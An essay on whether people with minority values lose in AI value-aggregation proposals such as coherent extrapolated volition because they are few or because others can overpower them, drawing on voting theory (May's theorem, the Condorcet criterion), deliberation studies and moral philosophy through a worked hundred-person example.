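# Do people with unusual values lose because they are few or because others can overpower them?

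## Being few, being overpowered, and losing

A value-selection process is any procedure that takes the values of many people and returns one set of values, or one outcome, for all of them. An election is a weak example, since the winners hold office for only a few years and work under a constitution. Writers on advanced AI have discussed a much stronger one, in which a machine powerful enough to shape the whole future takes its goals from humanity at large. In any such process, some people will be a minority in values, meaning that fewer than half of the participants share their ranking of the possible outcomes. These people seem bound to lose. One explanation is that they are few, and a different one is that other people have the power to impose an outcome on them.

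Ruth, an invented example, thinks the suffering of wild animals matters more than almost anything else about the future. She wants a sufficiently capable civilisation to end hunger, parasites and predation among animals, even if that also ended wild nature as people know it. Nearly everyone else wants the forests and oceans left roughly as they are. Some real people share Ruth's worry. In his 2013 essay *CEV*, Brian Tomasik had wild-animal suffering in mind when he considered the best-known proposal for having an AI settle such questions, and in a later note he was still apprehensive about the conclusions it might reach. If such a process settles the question for good and the forests stay as they are, Ruth seems to have lost, but it is much less clear whether she needed more allies or the same allies with more power.

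### Coherent extrapolated volition

Tomasik was worried about coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligent machine, once its builders know how to reliably give such a machine any goal. He did not want programmers to write their own moral principles into it, because they could be wrong and everyone after them would have to live with the mistake. He also wanted people alive today to have no reason to fight over what goes in. So the machine should work from people's volitions, which can differ from their stated choices. Someone who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, has a volition for box B. Extrapolating volitions means working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were,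 and had grown up farther together.

"Coherent" means that the machine acts where the extrapolated volitions agree and keeps options open where they don't, according to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of people who all want to survive but disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should keep them alive and not decide the toppings. Even so, Yudkowsky has the volitions of a whole population produce "a single final output decision", and Ruth would live under it like everyone else. That decision might be modest, such as a small set of background rules for everyone, or it might be to replace the machine with some other arrangement.

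Yudkowsky called this difficulty the "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He rejected the obvious alternative, giving each person their own extrapolated wish, because it couldn't be reversed. A collective process can later decide to split into individual ones, but a world of individual wishes has no way to rewrite the rules by which those individuals affect each other, so any error the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He then imagined that he belonged to a losing 5% whose philosophy works out to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He accepted that risk as better than being dead. He also expected that if he had wronged individuals by letting one extrapolated volition overrule another, the majority of extrapolated volitions would correct his mistake. That safeguard wouldn't help a 5% whom the majority still disagreed with after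 extrapolation.

### Telling numbers from power

To overpower people is to bring about an outcome despite their opposition, whether through a rule or by force. Fifty-one voters who pass a law over the objections of forty-nine have overpowered the minority without using force. Because voting gives a group more power as it grows, it is hard to tell in ordinary life whether people lose because they are few or because others can overpower them.

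To separate the effect of being few from that of being overpowered, we can hold one fixed and vary the other. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines a 51% majority who agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice if the other 49% suffered. If a powerful AI always picks the option that a majority prefers to each alternative, the 49% suffer as much as the AI can make them. In an ordinary country, the same majority would not get its way, because governments face checks and people who barely want to persecute half the population won't risk civil war to do it. The split is the same in both cases, but the majority faces much less resistance and risk when the AI acts for it. This is a thought experiment with an AI that cannot fail and a majority that never disagrees, and actual majorities have persecuted minorities at considerable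 harm to themselves. Still, it shows that the size of a minority does not alone determine how badly it does.

Arbital describes the opposite case, in which a minority gains power without gaining members. Suppose that 90% of humanity turn out, even after extrapolation, to be "selfish bastards" who would happily live in a world where it was legal to own artificial sentient beings as slaves, provided they were among the owners. The AI's sponsors belong to the remaining 10% and are horrified. If everyone's volition has equal weight, the slaveowners get their world. Arbital suggests extrapolating the sponsors separately and giving them an up-or-down vote on what everyone's volition produced. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards those parts of people that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The sponsors then vote again, and if they reject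 the new result, the AI shuts down.

So a tenth of humanity goes from helpless to able to stop the whole thing without growing any larger. The contributors can block a future they find intolerable, but they cannot bring about the one they would like best.

The other half of the test is to vary the numbers while holding power fixed. To isolate the effect of numbers, we have to fix the power of the group as a whole, rather than the power of each person. If each person keeps one vote and Ruth's ten allies become sixty, she wins, but the extra fifty people bring fifty votes with them, so both numbers and power have changed. By contrast, a group that holds a veto as a body can block the same things with ten members as with forty. Numbers might still matter as a justification, since many people think a larger group deserves a larger say, but that is a claim about what Ruth is owed and does not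 explain why she lost.

People with ordinary values can be at risk too. Cederborg asks his readers to take the position of Steve, an ordinary man with no special influence over an AI that takes its goals from billions of people. A sufficiently clever AI will find ways to achieve whatever goals it has concerning Steve, so those goals matter most to him, and he has no meaningful say in them. The argument assumes that Steve cannot protect himself from the AI, but not that he is in a minority. How worried he should be also depends on what his neighbours want for him. Most people's neighbours probably want nothing very terrible for them, but Ruth may have less reason than Steve to count on that.

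### A hundred people and three futures

A small numerical example makes the procedures easier to compare. Of 100 people, 90 hold one set of values and 10, including Ruth, hold another. In future A, wild nature carries on as it is. In future B, the suffering of wild animals ends, along with most of wild nature. In future C, a compromise, the forests stay and people remove the worst diseases and parasites from them. The table gives each person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is by that person's own values. It also lists a hostile option, H, which is available only in cases that mention it.

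| Outcome | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, the majority's favourite | 1 | 0 |
| B, the minority's favourite | 0 | 1 |
| C, the compromise | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| H, the hostile option | 1.01 | −10 |

Lotteries show what the utility numbers mean. A lottery, in this technical sense, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value for a person is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For Ruth, a lottery with a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of A has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Her utility for C is also 0.4, so she would be equally content with that lottery or with C for certain. Each of the 90 would be equally content with C for certain or with a lottery that has a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of B.

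The zero marks only the worse of A and B for the person concerned, not death or misery. Ruth's 1 is also not the same amount of anything as her neighbour's 1. Adding or comparing utilities across people requires normalising them, which means rescaling them onto a common measure. There is more than one way to do this.

In C, the majority gives up very little that it values. The example stipulates this, but Arbital makes a similar assumption about real people when it reassures animal-rights activists that most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence is running things. That seems plausible for factory farms but much less so for wilderness, which many people love as it is, including the predators.

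Option H is A with added harm to the ten, which the ninety would slightly like. Lotteries show how lopsided these preferences are. One of the 90 would give up a certain A for a gamble between H and B only if the chance of B were below about 1%. This illustrates Cederborg's point about civil war, since a slight risk is enough to deter the majority. Ruth would prefer a certain A to a gamble between B and H if the chance of H were more than one in eleven. The figures don't measure motives, so a majority that bore no ill will and merely liked the idea of spreading wildlife to other planets could have the same 1.01 and leave Ruth with the same −10.

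### Losing, compared with what

Someone loses if they get less, by their own values, than some benchmark, so whether they lose depends on the benchmark. Suppose the hundred people end up with C, which is worth 0.4 to Ruth.

Ruth has lost 0.6 compared with her best outcome, B. The majority has also lost by this measure, since C gives them 0.95 instead of 1. Compared with a proportional share, she has done well. One way to define such a share is as a lottery in which each side's favourite has a chance equal to that side's fraction of the population. For Ruth, that is a 10% chance of B and a 90% chance of A, with an expected value of 0.1, and C is worth four times as much. The majority's share is 0.9, so they also do better under C. Whether C is better for Ruth than the status quo depends on how much she values the present. If she puts it at 0.2, because animals are suffering now and nobody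 is doing much about it, C is a gain. If she puts it at 0.5, because the question is still open and she hopes to win people over, C is a loss, even if the majority thinks the compromise is generous.

None of the three benchmarks is obviously the right one. A person's own best outcome is too high a standard. Yudkowsky mentions a character called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the whole world, and by this benchmark Dennis loses under any arrangement that gives anyone else a say. Tomasik came to accept that cooperation is about "not getting everything you want in order to avoid getting nothing at all". In the numbers above, C corresponds to not getting everything and A to getting nothing.

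Cederborg argues that anything a powerful AI did, including nothing, would make somebody in a very large group worse off, even measured against the status quo, which looks like a more modest benchmark. His claim is that no Pareto improvement, meaning a change that helps someone and harms no one, exists for billions of people. He offers this more as an observation than a proof, but it is believable because so many people have wishes about how others live. If he is right, every procedure has losers by this benchmark, so finding a loser is no evidence against a procedure. "Status quo" is also ambiguous. It can mean the world as it is today or the course the world would take if nobody ran the process, and these differ greatly for a person who is ageing or ill.

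People can disagree about what a proportional share should divide and among whom. A reader's comment on Arbital's page lists options such as equal weight for each living person, equal weight for every creature whose wishes one could extrapolate, weight according to present influence, and equal weight for all humans who have ever lived. The commenter points out that equal weight for the living would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. Those people would lose heavily compared with the status quo, despite getting exactly their proportional share. A well-meaning new dictator of the world might redistribute everything equally or leave everything where it was, and people would justifiably object to either.

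As the commenter grants, a richer future might ease such conflicts for people who mainly want pleasant lives of their own. It would do much less for people like Ruth, who care what happens in the world at large. Giving her a tenth of the planet to run as she likes would not change how animals are treated on the other nine tenths.

### Where numbers and power come in

A procedure of this sort has several stages, and either numbers or power can do its work at any of them.

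Whether a group is a minority depends on who is counted. CEV counts the members of its extrapolation base, which Arbital defines as all humans now alive. One of its reasons for leaving out other mammals is that they do not sponsor the project, cannot block it, and will not get angry at people who ignore them. It leaves out the dead on similar grounds, since they cannot complain. Reasoning about power therefore helps set the total against which Ruth's ten look few. Power does not explain the whole boundary, because Arbital includes small children and uncontacted tribes, partly on the ground that ignoring powerless living people would be a rotten thing to do. A wider base might not help Ruth, either. Arbital warns that extrapolated animals might want things their human defenders would hate.

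The next choice is how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky held that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he conceded that they would still have a huge influence because they pick the starting definition of volition. Different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones. A person could be among the ninety under one definition and among the ten under another, with no say in which applies.

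The results then have to be combined, for example by voting, adding up utilities or bargaining. Each method gives different advantages to groups that are large, organised or care a great deal. CEV counts how strongly people want something as well as how many want it, so it is not a plain majority vote.

The last issue is enforcement, including whether the people in charge will let the result stand. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine, look at what it is about to do, and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. They could override it, but if they refused to look, they could not catch a genuine malfunction. People who don't control the machine have less power still. In ordinary politics they can strike, refuse to pay or take up arms, and a majority has to consider that before it decides anything. They have no such threat against a machine that can carry out any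 decision without difficulty.

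## How extrapolation changes who is in the minority

Ruth is in a minority of ten out of a hundred based on what those hundred people want today. CEV would instead count what they would want after a great deal of learning and reflection, which could considerably change the size of each side. This change comes before anyone votes or makes a threat, so a minority can stop being one without anyone using force, and people who were in a large majority can end up outnumbered.

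### A mistake about the forests

Suppose the 90 who favour A, the future where wild nature carries on as it is, do so for one of two reasons. Fifty care about animals as much as Ruth does but mistakenly believe that most wild animals live pleasant lives. The other forty love wilderness for its own sake, including its parasites.

CEV starts with what people would want if they knew more. Once the fifty know how the animals really live, they side with Ruth, and she is in a majority of 60. The forty are now the minority, though none of the hundred has changed their basic values. The new information ended the dispute between Ruth and the fifty, but it exposed another between the fifty and the forty, who had supported the same policy for incompatible reasons without noticing.

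Ruth could just as easily be the one who is mistaken. If most wild animals turn out to be too simple to suffer, her ten would join the ninety in favouring A, leaving no minority. Ruth would regard A as a disaster today but would be content with it if she were better informed. Whether she has lost, compared with her best outcome, therefore depends on whether we use her current values or her better-informed ones.

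More facts won't settle the dispute between the sixty and the forty, because the forty accept everything Ruth tells them about hunger and disease and still think a living wilderness is worth it. Only one of CEV's other steps could bring the two sides together.

### Thinking faster and being better

Thinking for longer can shrink disputes that are about means. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Similarly, both the sixty and the forty might come to like C, the compromise, if somebody thought of a way to remove the worst parasites without disturbing anything else.

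In Arbital's later version, faster thinking includes considering all the arguments, which can also create disagreement. Many people believe both that suffering is bad no matter who suffers and that humans should leave nature alone. They may never have noticed that these principles conflict when wild animals suffer. Once they notice, they have to choose between them, and people who used to agree on both may choose differently.

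The next step is to work out what people would want if they were more the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve and made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Arbital gives a milder example of someone who campaigns against green shoes for reasons that seem high-minded to him, until he sees his own emotions laid out and finds a lot of bitterness toward the people who wear them.

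This step could matter a great deal to an unpopular minority. The ninety only slightly preferred the hostile option H to A, so even a mild wish to be kinder might remove that preference. But Fred's hatred is removed only because he disapproves of it. If he were proud of hating Steve, or wished he had the nerve to act on it, becoming more like the person he wished to be would make things worse for Steve.

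### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how far a person's extrapolated wishes can be trusted. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is how unpredictable your volition is. If the best possible prediction gives a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out.

Muddle is self-contradiction in what a person wants. A muddled person would not want a banana if he got it and would complain if he didn't. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so whichever he gets, he would rather have had another.

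Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. The fifty who were wrong about the animals are probably at a short distance. Someone who has to choose between two cherished principles is more likely to be at a medium distance.

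These quantities affect which side counts for more. In the rules that Yudkowsky first proposed, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. Extrapolation can reduce the advantage this seems to give Ruth's ten, who have thought about wild animals for years while most of the others have barely considered them. It makes everyone think, and once the majority has fully worked out its love of wilderness, its preference is less muddled and therefore harder to counter.

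The same rules made it easier to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would hugely value cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Ruth's favourite future requires a vast, specific change to the world, so even a majority of 60 might not be enough. Her opponents only need the machine not to make that change. But Ruth might not face this obstacle, because later in the same essay Yudkowsky withdrew the rules from the starting procedure, or at least made their place in it doubtful. He worried that if every change required a compromise, nobody could ever remove that requirement.

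If spread and muddle are too great, the machine should leave the problem pending, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Leaving a question pending seems harmless for pizza toppings, but for wild animals it means the forests stay as they are, which is outcome A. An unresolved dispute therefore favours people who prefer what would have happened anyway, and Ruth is not one of them.

### Whether everyone would end up agreeing

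If extrapolation brought everyone to the same values, nobody would end up in a minority. The philosopher Michael Smith defended this kind of convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it, and all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. Part of his evidence was that moral argument tends to bring people into agreement.

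Moral views have changed a lot. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad to see that slavery had ended, but he expects that even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. Almost nobody accepted it in 1800, and accepting it later became ordinary, so a tiny minority can turn out to be early rather than wrong by later standards. This change is weaker evidence that reflection leads everyone to the same moral views, because we have seen only one history, and in it ending American slavery took a war as well as arguments.

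Sharon Street (2009), in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, argues that reflection need not lead to agreement. She considers an "ideally coherent Caligula", a person who wants above all to make others suffer, has no other values that conflict with torture, and has made no mistake of fact or logic. Street accepts that this man, given his values, has reason to torture people, although she stresses how unlike real people he would have to be. Smith would say that somebody with such desires is not fully rational. They disagree about whether rationality can determine what people should ultimately want, or only help them be consistent about what they already want. If it can only do the latter, Ruth and the forty can reflect perfectly and still disagree.

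The proposal does not depend on Smith being right. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory for everyone to find. Arbital also describes it as unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions.

Some people more modestly hope that extrapolating almost any one person would give much the same result as extrapolating everyone. After reflection, a decent person might choose to take everyone else's wishes into account. In a very rich future, their selfish wants would also be satisfied quickly, leaving nearly everything for others. But abundance would not settle the dispute between Ruth and the forty, and a decent person who consulted both would still need a way to decide between them.

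People widely regarded as wicked are a hard test of that hope. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that much of what looks like evil in dictators comes from their position. They buy off cronies and crush rivals because they would otherwise lose power, and Putin would have little reason to keep doing so if he no longer had to worry about losing it. According to the essay, the great majority of humans, bad actors included, would probably want a future full of flourishing people.

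That would still leave some people very badly off. The essay concedes that someone who really hated Bob might torment him and thousands of other enemies forever. It treats this harm as small compared with the good the same person would do elsewhere. That may be right for humanity as a whole, but Bob has lost by any benchmark.

In the comments, the essay's author and a reader discussed religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. The author expected the wish to fade once a zealot knew everything about the world, since almost nobody is committed enough to keep the religious belief behind it. The reader replied that the wish might no longer depend on the belief. The zealot may have first wanted a hell because God wanted one, but now simply think that a just world contains one. If so, he would still want to build it after learning that there is no God.

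Some everyday evidence supports the optimistic view. People who lose their faith don't usually seem to keep hoping that others will burn in hell. But they generally also join a different social world with its own opinions about cruelty, so we can't be sure that the new facts changed their wishes. Extrapolation could help with people who want terrible things because they have never reflected or have reflected badly. It wouldn't help with someone who reflects well and still wants terrible things, and it might make that person's wishes count for more because they would no longer be muddled.

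### Whether there is one right answer

So far I have assumed that each person has a single extrapolated volition, even if it is hard to find. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) questions this. It examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. It raises problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity, and concludes that the idealised self can't serve as a privileged standard without strong empirical assumptions. On Carlsmith's account, people can't forever aim at the self they would become, and have to partly create that self.

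Indeterminacy in extrapolation matters most for counting how many people are on each side. Ruth's opponents might reach different conclusions depending on whether they heard the case for wilderness or the case against it first. A defender of extrapolation can answer that a well-informed person would know about this effect, dislike it, and keep thinking until the order stopped mattering. That would work for some people, but others might have several possible final views, each stable once reached. Tomasik thinks that human values consist of a thousand random shards of intuition, and that small differences in which shards the algorithm emphasises could change the outcome drastically. If he is right, whoever picks the method might unknowingly decide whether Ruth ends up in the minority.

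David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises a related difficulty about advisers who know everything about the lives a person might lead. Living one life can change what it would be like to live another, so it isn't clear that any single adviser could appreciate them all. Sobel also worried that a vastly improved self might find the original's life so hopeless that it would recommend death. In a comment on Arbital, a reader responds by suggesting that the improved self be allowed only knowledge and skills the original could have acquired with enough time and resources. It would then see the original as misinformed but able to learn. That seems sensible, and it would also keep the improved self closer to the original. But even a modestly improved Ruth would vote in Ruth's place, and the two might not want the same things.

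### Growing up farther together

CEV extrapolates people together, so the machine has to estimate how they would influence each other. Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to work out who you would become alone in a padded cell, because people grow up among others and some of the forces that make them nicer are social. The machine could leave out influences that people would not want included, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show.

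The correlation between people's conclusions can matter more than how persuasive anyone is. Suppose each of the fifty people has a 70% chance of siding with Ruth after reflection. On average she gains 35 of them, but she needs 41 to reach a majority of 51 people. If the fifty reach their conclusions independently, her chance of gaining at least 41 is about 4%. If they influence each other so much that they always end up on the same side, she has a 70% chance of gaining all fifty and a 30% chance of gaining nobody.

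It is also unclear why the ten might come to agree with the ninety. Ruth might give up her view because the ninety had better reasons, or because she got tired of being in the minority. Either way, the result would look like agreement. Running the extrapolation again with the same arguments, but with ninety people starting on Ruth's side and ten on the other, could help distinguish the two. If the group ended up favouring A both times, the reasons probably persuaded people. If it favoured A the first time and B the second, people were mostly adopting the majority view, and Ruth would have lost her values before any vote because few people shared them.

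Nothing in Yudkowsky's description guarantees that CEV would pass this test. He saw the danger in ordinary life, where he thought a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate your wishes past the point where you would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should stop there, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to a machine, which could extrapolate much further and would treat Ruth's protest today as only one consideration.

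### Who is in the base

Who is in the minority depends on whom the machine extrapolates. Ruth's group starts as a minority of ten among the hundred people. Suppose twelve of the hundred pay for the project, and seven of them belong to her group. If only contributors count, she starts in the majority, though nobody's values have changed. Counting only a selected group, such as Nobel laureates, would create yet another majority. A selected group might also agree more readily than humanity does, but perhaps only because the selection excluded people who would have objected.

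If the base included a thousand mammals with equal weight, the hundred humans would be about 9% of it, and the animals would not necessarily side with Ruth. Another of Arbital's reasons for leaving animals out is that their inclusion shouldn't be fixed in advance. If people would decide after enough thought that animals should have a say, people's extrapolated volitions can give animals one. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chimpanzees, whom the majority could admit to citizenship in a later round.

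Arbital recognises that the same argument could exclude most of humanity. The contributors might extrapolate only themselves and say that if including everyone else is a good idea, their own extrapolated volitions will do so. Arbital's reasons for including the rest of humanity are fairness and avoiding a fight over who rules the world, which raises the separate question of whether weights should be equal or follow power. Leaving animals out also disadvantages Ruth in particular, because if animals have no weight of their own, anyone who wants to protect them has to use some of their own influence to do it. According to Arbital, this is reasonable, since the programmers have no particular reason to listen to Ruth rather than to someone who doesn't care about animals.

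Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue for counting everyone. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are unusually cautious and afraid of getting their own values wrong, and who ask what advice they would give to an atheist building the same machine. They would like to tell him to count only Muslims, but he would never listen, and the same sort of advice would let him count only atheists. So they tell him to count the whole world. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they also tell him to extrapolate people far, which they expect will lead everyone to accept Islam. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that result, but he can accept the same advice.

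A group that would lose a vote today may support extrapolation because it expects to be in the majority afterward, and several groups can expect this at once. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to let experiment decide, and concedes that such agreement is easier before the result is known. The groups can't all be right, and those that are wrong will have helped build a machine that acts against their present values, which they may discover too late to withdraw.

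### What discussion does to real disagreements

Nobody can run an extrapolation, but researchers have studied people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the original questions again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and colleagues, 2013) compares how participants in several such polls ranked the options before and after deliberating.

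They were testing whether preferences became closer to single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone likes the options less and less as they move away from their favourite in either direction. The three futures fit this pattern in the order A, C, B. The ninety like A best, C next and B least, while Ruth's ten have the opposite ranking. Someone who liked A best, B next and C, the compromise, least would break the pattern.

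After deliberation, the rankings moved closer to this pattern, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, but they seem to have reached a better shared understanding of what the dispute was about. If extrapolation worked like this, Ruth and the forty would understand each other very well, but she would still need votes to get her way.

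Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, found more movement in people's views. They gave a language model, now several generations old, the written opinions of people in small groups discussing social and political questions. The model drafted a statement of the group's common ground, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred these statements to those written by human mediators, and they often moved toward a shared position. The successful statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position. Someone like Ruth might therefore have real influence over how a group qualifies its support for leaving the forests alone, while the support itself stays mostly intact.

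In Yudkowsky's terms, both studies observed changes at a very short distance. Participants learned some facts and heard some arguments over a few hours or days, but nobody came to think much faster or became the person they wished to be. The studies also differ from extrapolation in that dissenters could hear everyone out and keep their opinions.

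## Majority rule when the majority agrees on everything

Even if Ruth and her neighbours understand each other perfectly, they may still want different futures and need a way to choose. The most familiar way is to vote and let the larger side win. Majority rule makes power depend directly on numbers, because any group with more than half the votes can get whatever it agrees on, however strongly everyone else objects.

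In a vote between A, where wild nature continues, and B, where the suffering of wild animals ends, A wins by 90 to 10. A also beats the compromise, C, by 90 to 10. Ruth gets 0, less than she would have got from either a proportional share or the compromise. The ninety would have lost little by accepting C, but their ballots record only which future they prefer, not by how much.

More allies would not help Ruth until she had at least half the votes. If her group grew from ten people to forty-nine out of a hundred, she would still get 0, and at fifty-one she would get 1. Forty-nine people are not a small minority, but against a united majority they have no more power than ten.

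### May's theorem

There is a well-known mathematical argument for majority rule. Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when there are two options, only majority rule meets three conditions. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, describe the conditions as follows:

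- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on who holds which preference.
- Neutrality: the result doesn't depend on which option has which name, so no option gets a head start.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and one more person switches to it, it wins outright.

To see why these conditions lead to majority rule, suppose 100 people vote and nobody abstains. Anonymity means only the number of votes for each option can matter. Suppose the vote splits 50–50. If the rule picked A, neutrality would require it to pick B once we swapped the two names. But the count would still be 50–50, so the same count would produce two different results. The rule must therefore declare a tie. If one person then switches to A, positive responsiveness makes A the sole winner at 51 to 49, and A keeps winning as more people switch.

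Together, the conditions exclude most of what might protect Ruth, even though they sound like simple fairness. A veto for her and her nine allies would violate anonymity. A ban on options that hurt people would violate neutrality, and so would requiring a two-thirds vote for any change to the forests. A rule that calls every close vote a tie would violate positive responsiveness. Giving extra weight to people who care more would require information that a ranking of the options doesn't contain.

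May's theorem doesn't exclude one fair-sounding alternative, because it only covers rules that return a winner or a tie, not probabilities. The hundred could put their ballots in a hat, draw one and adopt the option marked on it. This lottery treats all people and all options alike, and each extra vote improves an option's chances. Ruth would have a 10% chance of getting B, which is exactly her proportional share.

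### More than two options

The Condorcet criterion is the usual way to extend majority rule to more than two options. If one option would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, it is called the Condorcet winner, and the criterion requires the voting rule to choose it. In the running example, A is the Condorcet winner among A, B and C.

Sometimes no option beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose one person ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. This can't happen when there is a solid majority, meaning that more than half of the voters agree on every question, because the option they like best beats all the others.

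May's three conditions no longer single out one rule when there are more than two options. Points systems also meet them, and can sometimes stop a majority. Suppose that 51 people dislike the other 49, and everyone ranks three options: A, B and the hostile option H, now aimed at the 49. The 51 rank them H, A, B. The 49, who this time are ordinary lovers of wilderness rather than Ruth's allies, rank them A, B, H. If a first place is worth two points and a second place one, A gets 149 points, H gets 102 and B gets 49. A wins, although 51 people prefer H.

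But if someone takes B off the ballot, H beats A by 51 to 49. Whether the 49 suffer therefore depends on whether B is listed, even though B was never close to winning. Horan and colleagues rule this out with a fourth condition, that removing unchosen options must not change the choice. They prove that wherever a Condorcet winner exists and nobody is indifferent between options, choosing that winner is the only rule that meets all four conditions. On most wider ranges of preferences, no rule meets all four. Dasgupta and Maskin derive majority rule from a different list of conditions, one of which is that voters can't gain by misreporting their rankings.

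These are good reasons to like the Condorcet criterion in an ordinary election. They are also reasons to pick H in this example.

### What a solid 51% can do

When H is on the ballot in the original example, it beats A, B and C by 90 to 10 each. Under H rather than A, each of the 90 voters in the majority gains 0.01 and each of the 10 in the minority loses 10.

Cederborg's argument about the mildly hostile 51% applies to a whole class of AIs. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he calls a powerful AI a Condorcet AI if it bases its decisions on what billions of extrapolated people want and picks outcomes that satisfy the Condorcet criterion. The majority's favourite future gets at least 51% of the votes in a one-on-one vote against any other, so it is the Condorcet winner and every Condorcet AI has to choose it, however little the majority cares.

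Lotteries might seem to help, since they let people divide the chances of an outcome they can't share. Suppose three people each want to rule the other two. Each gets 1 from ruling, 0 from living under someone else and 0.1 from having no ruler. Having no ruler beats each would-be ruler by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But all three would rather draw lots to choose a ruler, which gives each an expected value of a third. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant has proposed the Lottery Condorcet Criterion, a version of the Condorcet criterion in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes.

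Lotteries bring back the problem of cycles. A coin toss between two of the three people beats the three-way draw by two votes to one, and the person left out can then offer one of those two a better deal. Garrabrant responded by looking for a lottery over lotteries that no other could beat. *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, a follow-up post, states the unproved conjecture that one always exists.

None of this matters when a majority agrees on everything. Any lottery other than H for certain has some chance of giving the 51% something they like less than H. So they prefer H for certain to every other lottery, and the lottery version of the criterion picks it. Any other division of chances the 49% propose will lose to it by 51 to 49.

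The argument works only if the majority agrees on everything, or at least on enough that nobody can win over its members with a deal. If some of the 51 also cared about something the 49 could offer, such as better music or a bigger share of the stars, two of them might join the 49 and give them a majority. In ordinary politics, majorities shift from issue to issue, so people who win one vote have reason to keep in mind that they may lose the next. Cederborg suggests that extrapolation could make solid majorities more of a concern, especially if many people turn out to value sharing the majority's values for its own sake.

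It also requires the majority to be certain of winning, since the ninety would settle for A rather than run even a small risk of ending up with B. And it requires enforcement to take no effort, because H isn't worth much effort to them, and suppressing a large minority by force usually takes a lot.

A majority with strong preferences might accept both the risk and the sacrifice, so Cederborg's argument is most useful as a warning about mild preferences.

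### The old fear of majorities

James Madison raised this problem in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787). He argued that voting protects against a hostile minority, because everyone else can outvote it, but lets a hostile majority sacrifice other people's rights. His remedy was a large republic, where more people and more interests would make a majority less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. If it did share one, its members would find it harder to discover how many they were and to act together.

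CEV would count everybody alive, so it would apply to the largest possible republic. That is reassuring on Madison's first point, because eight billion people are unlikely to agree on everything. But his second obstacle would disappear, because working out what everyone wants would also show how large each group was, and the members of a majority wouldn't have to find each other or organise.

Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), asked where a person wronged by the majority could turn. Public opinion is the majority's opinion, the legislature represents the majority, the executive answers to it, and the jury is the majority with the right to give verdicts. John Stuart Mill added in *On Liberty* (1859) that a majority can tyrannise without passing laws, through disapproval and the pressure to conform. Ruth might face Mill's problem during extrapolation, if she gave up her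 view only because she was tired of being in the minority, and Tocqueville's problem afterwards.

### The case for equal votes

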